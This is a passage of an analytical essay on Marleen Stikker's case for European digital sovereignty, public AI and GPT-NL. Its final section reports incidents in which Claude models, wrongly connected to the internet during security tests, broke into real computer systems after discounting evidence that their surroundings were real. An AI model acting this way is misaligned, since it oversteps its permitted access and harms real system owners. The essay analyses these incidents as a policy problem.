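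Greet Prins, a Christian Democrat, quoted a former head of the British intelligence service MI6 as saying that Europe's own rules held back its innovation. Stikker had argued in her opening statement that this depends on the rules. She said that if the law and tenders require interoperability, small firms will comply first, because a large firm's business depends on keeping customers from leaving. The argument works for interoperability, but Passchier conceded that other rules are harder on small firms, which have to hire lawyers and compliance officers before they start building anything.

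Another senator, Van Gasteren of the farmers' party BBB, wondered whether the problem was temporary. America might have a different government in four years, while Europe's plan could take ten or twenty. Stikker answered that Palantir and SpaceX had also benefited from Democratic administrations, and that people close to Trump reject democracy itself. Her answer shows how close the companies are to the state, but not that the next president would cut off Europe. Schaake gave a better reply, that the aim is to reduce a risk and nobody has to predict what will happen. On that view, migration is a kind of insurance, and one can compare its cost with the damage it insures against.

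Van Gasteren also brought up China's "sneaky tech", which he said sits in small components everywhere. Stikker replied that Europe has hardly any raw materials for chips and has to deal with China to get them, but she didn't address the components. On China, her paper adds only TikTok. That leaves a gap in a case built on the fear of being switched off, because Chinese companies make most of the inverters that connect Europe's solar panels to the grid, and manufacturers can often control them remotely. Her criteria would work as well for Chinese suppliers as for American ones, but she doesn't apply them to China.

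### A European stack, but whose?

Stikker referred the senators to EuroStack, a proposal for Europe to build or secure its own technology at every layer, from raw materials and chips to cloud and AI. People with different aims use the name. In a report for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, Francesca Bria and colleagues estimated the investment at €300 billion over ten years. In March 2025, about a hundred companies and associations, including Airbus and the French cloud provider OVHcloud, asked the European Commission to have public bodies buy European technology and to set up an infrastructure fund.

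Stikker would consider a European firm as dominant as Amazon a failure, even if it met the aims of that industrial plan, because customers would be locked in again, this time by a handful of European companies. She wants the critical resources held as a commons, with many firms selling services around them. Passchier agreed and warned that Europe would otherwise have America's problem in thirty years.

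Stikker's idea of a commons is clearest for software and standards, which everyone can use at once. It is hard to see how it would work for raw materials, which she also wants to manage as a commons. Two batteries can't use the same lithium at once, and she doesn't say which community would decide who gets it. The lower layers of the technology stack, such as raw materials and chips, would also take much longer than the two to five years she gives. She acknowledged that even ASML, Europe's strongest company in the chip industry, has to follow American limits on what it may sell.

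The Dutch government has not wanted to break with American suppliers. Its 2023 agenda for digital "open strategic autonomy" was to stay open where possible and protect where necessary. Stikker sounded more radical when she told the senators that the migration to the cloud must stop and go into reverse, but a few minutes later she said she did not favour drastic steps and would settle for a plan spread over several years. In practice, her position is closer to the government's than the rhetoric suggests. They differ on whether buyers must justify choosing an American service or justify leaving one.

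Some of what she wanted has happened. The Netherlands, France, Germany and Italy founded the Digital Commons European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, or DC-EDIC, which started work in December 2025 and supports open alternatives in AI, cloud computing and cybersecurity. "This is a hopeful first step," she said in Waag Futurelab's *Marleen Stikker on DC-Edic in Trouw*, adding that digital commons require parties that are not private. But the consortium's members are states, and she had told the senators that she did not want the state to do everything. How much say the consortium gives the people who build and use the code will determine whether it supports commons or just state-funded software.

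In June 2026 the European Commission followed with a tech sovereignty package that included an open-source strategy. The strategy sets out the Commission's intentions but does not oblige local governments to change how they buy e-mail services.

### Two tests in October 2026

On the evening of 20 October 2026, news spread of two critical flaws in PHP, an open-source programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. Waag Futurelab took parts of its own website offline as a precaution. EenVandaag's *Lek in programmeertaal PHP* (2026) listed other sites that were offline, including the news broadcaster RTL Nieuws and DigiD, the login for Dutch government services. The national cyber security centre (NCSC) replaced its site with a notice titled *Onze website is tijdelijk niet beschikbaar*.

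Waag had written in its IT report that one advantage of using many separate systems is that they never all fail at once. But several of the programs on its list, including Drupal, WordPress, Nextcloud and Matomo, are written in PHP, so they share a weakness even though they come from different makers. Van der Ceelen (2026), in *PHP vulnerabilities expose the risks of hidden dependencies*, warned that organisations were not immediately out of danger once the developers had released updates.

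Open code helped with the repair because anyone could inspect the fix and install it for free. The episode partly supports Stikker's case for funding maintenance. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund had already paid for a security audit of part of PHP's core. The audit was published in April 2025, and critical flaws still turned up eighteen months later.

A week before the PHP alarm, Amsterdam police seized a server from a data centre in the city. It belonged to Autistici/Inventati (A/I), an Italian volunteer group that had given left-wing organisations free e-mail and websites for twenty-five years. The American government had designated A/I a terrorist entity in August for serving Antifa. According to *Amsterdam police seize server belonging to leftist internet service provider A/I* (de Koning, 2026), A/I then lost its bank account and domain name, and the volunteers closed the group down. The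 seizure became known after someone asked a Waag employee to collect the server.

A/I had done much of what Stikker recommends. It was a non-profit and kept its servers in Europe, but it still needed a bank and an internet address, and it lost both. Its address ended in .org, a domain that an organisation in Virginia manages. It was probably encryption that protected its users. A former insider told de Koning that the server was encrypted and held nothing that could harm users.

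European hosting changes who has to cooperate. Under the 2018 CLOUD Act, a US court can order an American provider to hand over data it stores in Europe. A/I was not an American provider, so the US government had to ask the Dutch authorities for legal assistance, and they could have examined the request. A police spokesperson said of the request, "You simply carry that out." The extra step protects people only if officials are prepared to refuse. The Dutch cloud providers' association demanded an explanation, and the opposition MP Barbara Kathmann spoke of a dangerous precedent, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Police quietly seize left-wing activist server for US government*.

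A foreign company can also buy a European supplier. Gore-Langton mentions similar fears about Solvinity, which hosts DigiD and may be sold to an American firm. Stikker warned the senators about this kind of sale, and a preference for European suppliers at the time of the tender would not prevent it. The contract would have to let the government leave if the owner changes, and the government would need an alternative to switch to.

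## What she wants done about AI, 2023 to 2026

Stikker regards AI as the latest product of companies she already distrusted. As she did in 2019, she asks who owns the technology and at whose expense they profit. In July 2023, eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Dutch public broadcaster HUMAN raised the worry that AI would soon lead a life of its own. She called this "onzin" (nonsense) in *Het is tijd om van onze techno-angst af te komen* (2023).

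She explained her position more fully that autumn in *Education sector should demand compensation from AI companies*, an interview in the university magazine Cursor. She divided the critics of AI into two camps. One warns that AI will subjugate humanity. She said this camp comes mostly from the industry, and she called its warnings unscientific and mainly advertising, because frightened politicians then turn for help to the people who released the technology. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was publicly asking for regulation while his company lobbied against the European law. The other camp, which includes Stikker, looks at what AI already does and asks whose data the companies use.

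Altman's motives don't determine whether the warnings are true. Some of the best-known people who gave them in 2023, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, did not run an AI company, and Hinton had just left Google to speak freely.

By 2025 she was attacking the promises made about AI more than the fears. According to the Eerste Kamer record, she told the Dutch Senate that people had become entangled in a story in which AI will save them. In her view, this story is about the business model of AI companies, which invest hundreds of billions in the hope that everyone believes it. She made the same argument about Uber's investors in 2019, when the sums were smaller. In *Werk aan de winkel*, a 2025 interview in Boekman, she said that AI has no motives of its own, but its owners want profit and power.

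She doesn't want AI banned. She told *Boekman*, a culture journal, how much she liked an installation in which an AI and a growing cucumber plant respond to each other.

### Text and pictures taken without asking

Stikker calls the training of AI on other people's work the greatest cultural robbery in human history. She told Cursor that AI companies had "looted" Waag's website, even though its Creative Commons licence forbids commercial use.

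European law is less clear than the word robbery suggests. A 2019 directive lets companies copy works they can lawfully access to analyse them by computer, unless the owner has reserved the rights, which for online works must be done in a machine-readable form. A company that can rely on this exception needs no licence, so the terms of a Creative Commons licence may not bind it. The courts have yet to settle whether the exception covers training chatbots. But some of the copying was plainly illegal. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, although the American judge had accepted training on books it had bought.

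In *AI en Big Tech* (2023), Stikker proposed expropriating the companies' data collections and placing them under public supervision as an "AI data commons". She admitted that this was radical. It is also hard to reconcile with her own complaint, because a photographer who never agreed to let a company use her pictures has not agreed to let the public use them either. Because data can be copied, a government that seized a collection would also have to make the company delete its own copy, probably on a server in America, and the models it had trained on the data.

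That year she also suggested that universities explore a claim for damages, since they bear the cost of new exams and of protecting research integrity. They would have to show how much of that cost a particular company caused.

### Approval before use

Stikker told the senators that medicine is the only field that introduces AI decently, because trials and ethics committees come first. Elsewhere, AI appeared in recruitment software, office programs and schools before anybody had decided whether it should be on the market, and the public had to get used to it. She had made the same comparison when she told Cursor that nobody argues a country must accept a new drug at once or miss out.

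A drug trial, however, tests one substance for one illness, while the same language model may be used to summarise minutes, mark essays and reject job applicants. A regulator could hardly test the model for every use, but it could approve particular ones, and the EU's AI Act does something like this. The Act lists high-risk uses, including recruitment and education, and requires the maker to test the system and document its risks before selling it. For most of these uses, though, the maker does the checking itself and doesn't need an outside committee's approval.

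In her position paper for the Senate, Stikker called American pressure to weaken the Act completely misplaced. Six months later the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, the part of the Act that comes closest to what she wants, which were due in August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The duties for makers of general-purpose models, such as publishing a summary of the training data, had already begun in August 2025.

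She is not fully satisfied with the Act either, and told the senators that it takes the same consumer-market approach as privacy law. Compulsory trials would be harder for a Dutch start-up than for Microsoft, a drawback she didn't discuss.

### Energy and water

Stikker also wants an environmental impact assessment for AI. It would cover energy, water and land, and the government would have to say whom a new data centre is meant to serve. Dutch politicians have argued for years over whether farmers may keep more pigs and cows, because the nitrogen from manure damages protected nature. She asked the senators whether the country should talk about data in the same way and allow some but not others.

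The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity and that their consumption would more than double by 2030. That share is small, but a data centre can still overload a local grid. Assessing each site would identify this problem. Stikker also wants to assess policy, which is harder because somebody has to decide whether a use of AI is worth the electricity. Marietje Schaake told the same hearing that consumption figures are also often missing. One company reports its worldwide consumption for the year, while another reports nothing.

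### Public AI

Stikker's alternative is public AI, AI whose computing power, data and models are publicly accessible, publicly accountable and run for public purposes. Her position paper refers to a May 2025 white paper by Open Future, a European think tank. The white paper treats publicness as a matter of degree and looks at each of the three components.

Developers without access to a public supercomputer usually have to rent computing power, often from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Data can be a commons, with conditions that keep one company from taking most of the benefit. The white paper calls for at least one fully open model, close in ability to the best commercial ones, to remain permanently available. Full openness goes further than open weights, which let anyone download and run a model's trained parameters even if its training data are secret. The European consortium OpenEuroLLM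 has come close to full openness with Prelude 9B. It published the parameters, the training code, the logs and a large part of the data, according to WATTBA's *Europees open AI-model Prelude laat iedereen zien hoe het is gemaakt* (2026).

The Netherlands is getting more public computing power from the Dutch AI Factory, a supercomputer and expertise centre in Groningen. The EU's supercomputing partnership, three Dutch ministries and a regional development programme are paying for it. Half of the computing time will go to European calls and half to Dutch projects selected through open calls, according to TNO, the research organisation that will run the expertise centre. But the factory will not run AI services. A city could help train a chatbot there but would need another computer to run it every day, and if it rented that computer from Microsoft, it would be dependent on the company again.

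### GPT-NL

The best Dutch test of the idea is GPT-NL, a language model that TNO has been building since 2023 with the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities. Its public budget is €13.5 million.

Stikker told the senators in May 2025 that the country was sending GPT-NL out "with far too little money". Schleswig-Holstein expected to save more on licences in a single year than GPT-NL's whole budget. According to slides by the GPT-NL (2026) team, training took 88 Nvidia chips and three passes of about six weeks each, which would cost some €700,000 at a commercial rent of roughly €2.50 per chip per hour. Most of the budget must have gone to other things, and TNO's *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026) mentions a team of about 25 people who had to collect the data lawfully and remove personal details. At full power the chips would have used about 200 megawatt-hours,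 as much as some 80 Dutch households use in a year, so an environmental assessment would find little to object to in the electricity used for training.

Her other complaint was that GPT-NL needed good Dutch words but its developers had forgotten to invite the writers and scientists they come from. Dutch is indeed scarce in the openly licensed part of the training data, making up roughly 7 per cent. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) reports that this part contains 36 billion Dutch tokens (words or parts of words), compared with about 207 billion in English and 232 billion of computer code.

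Two months after the hearing, the commercial news publishers agreed to supply their archives, according to TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025). Professional users will pay for a licence, and part of the fee will go to the data suppliers. TNO had also held sessions with libraries and universities, so her complaint was too sweeping about scientists. It still has some force for writers, since the publishers' deal is not with the people who write for them, and novelists need a separate one.

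The suppliers can join a Content Board that, according to TNO's *GPT-NL*, gives them a say in the model's future. That makes GPT-NL more of a commons than ChatGPT, but TNO and its partners still run it, and the board is for people who own data, not for citizens who only use the model.

GPT-NL also shows that consent and openness can conflict. The source code is open, but organisations have to request the trained parameters and accept a licence. TNO wants to know who uses the model so that it can tell them when a supplier withdraws its data. But it can't remove a newspaper from a trained model. A publisher that leaves is paid until the next version comes out, according to Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026). If anyone could download GPT-NL, as they can with Prelude, TNO would no longer know who uses it and would probably lose some licence income.

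Five organisations or projects began testing GPT-NL in early 2026. One test compares it with the model behind a tool that helps civil servants write plain letters about debts and benefits. Another uses it in Gem, a chatbot that nearly thirty municipalities use. The trials last three to six months. They are the closest anyone has come to the introduction Stikker asks for, although the makers and their customers judge the results rather than an independent committee. TNO is also running its own test. Its staff use Microsoft's Copilot by default and will switch to GPT-NL for documents that are too sensitive for Copilot.

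TNO planned a wider release for the second half of 2026. In November it reported that the newspaper publisher DPG Media was trying the model in its newsroom.

Stikker also complained to the senators that American software had transcribed a Dutch AI conference in bad Dutch while she was speaking, and said the country had handed over its language. Public bodies have since signed a statement of intent to build a Dutch speech model, according to Dutch IT Channel's *Overheid lanceert soeverein spraakmodel HOSAN*.

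### Whose values go in

From January to June 2026, Waag Futurelab and TNO studied how the public can help align a language model, or get it to behave in line with shared values. They planned to compare existing methods of participation, test one on GPT-NL with civil society organisations, and produce recommendations for GPT-NL and an overview of methods. Waag does not name the method or report any findings in its description of the project.

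Such a method could matter after a model has learned to predict text, when its makers train it further on examples of instructions with good answers. GPT-NL had about 10,000 of these examples, and for each one, one person wrote the instruction and another wrote the answer. The writers decide, for example, how the model replies to somebody who can't pay a fine. A panel of people with debts could write or reject some of the answers. They would soon disagree, and someone would then have to choose, a problem the Public Stack also left unresolved.

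The public came in late by Stikker's own standard, because TNO had already chosen the purpose and the data and largely finished the basic training when the project started.

### Can a public model keep up?

GPT-NL is better at summarising than older models such as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, but that is a low standard in 2026. Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, over six times GPT-NL's whole budget, and the largest companies have since spent far more.

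GPT-NL's makers want it to be "good enough" rather than to catch up, a strategy that Saskia Lensink, who manages the product, defends in IO+'s *GPT-NL opens up* (2026). She gives its main uses as summarising and answering questions about supplied documents. She also concedes that the model still needs work on simplifying text, which is awkward because letters in plain language are one of the first things the government wants from it.

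The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, if a council now pays €100,000 a year to have a model answer letters, the same quality would cost about €7,700 next year and €600 the year after. A public service willing to stay two years behind the best models could therefore get most of what it needs for very little.

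But Epoch's estimate concerns the price of using models, and much of the fall comes from the work of the companies Stikker wants to leave, whose own prices are falling too. A council that can get a better commercial model for almost nothing will have reason to pay GPT-NL's licence fee only on grounds such as confidentiality, lawful data and independence. The government has not committed to GPT-NL either. Digital Government, its website on digitalisation, lists a plan to use GPT-NL "or other open language models". For some work, such as finding security flaws before an attacker does, using a model two years behind would be dangerous, so a "good enough" model would have to be close to the best.

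### The Chinese shortcut

Downloading an open-weight model and training it further on Dutch text is a cheaper way to get a good public model. The best open-weight models are Chinese and only some months behind the leading American models. TNO decided against building on an existing model because it would not know what data that model had been trained on.

In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. Technology already released as open source would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing. A ministry that runs a Chinese model on its own servers would therefore keep it, whatever Beijing decides. It would be much less dependent on its supplier than a ministry that uses Microsoft email, which stops working if Microsoft ends the service. But it would still depend on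 China for the next version, and a model without a successor quickly falls behind.

The model could also avoid subjects that the Chinese government censors, or contain faults that nobody can trace because the training data are secret. Stikker's demand for open data would rule out most of these models. She has not said whether Europe should use them until it has its own.

GPT-NL has a dependence of this kind too, since its chips came from Nvidia, an American company.

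### When a model goes beyond its task

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they did.

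Stikker could point out that people set the tasks and made the error, and that the incidents can be explained without an AI that has motives of its own. Yet nobody at Anthropic wanted the break-ins, so no one could have predicted them from the owners' motives. A system can do harm by pursuing the goal it was given too single-mindedly. In 2023 she grouped this kind of worry with those she dismissed, but it now belongs among the present-day problems she says deserve attention.

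Public ownership does little directly to prevent this kind of accident. A ministry that trained a powerful model by the same methods and gave it the same tools could have the same accident. But the ministry might feel less pressure to release the model quickly, and outsiders could examine how the model was trained, which would help them find the cause.

Her medical comparison is more useful here than her views on ownership. The harm happened during tests, and a hospital ethics committee has to approve a trial before it starts, including the precautions for the people it might hurt. A committee for AI could ask whether the test computer is cut off from the internet. But unlike a drug, which a medicines agency can take off the market, an open model can't be recalled once thousands of people have downloaded it. This hardly matters for a weak model like GPT-NL. If Europe builds the near-frontier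 open model that the white paper proposes, the approval would have to come before publication.
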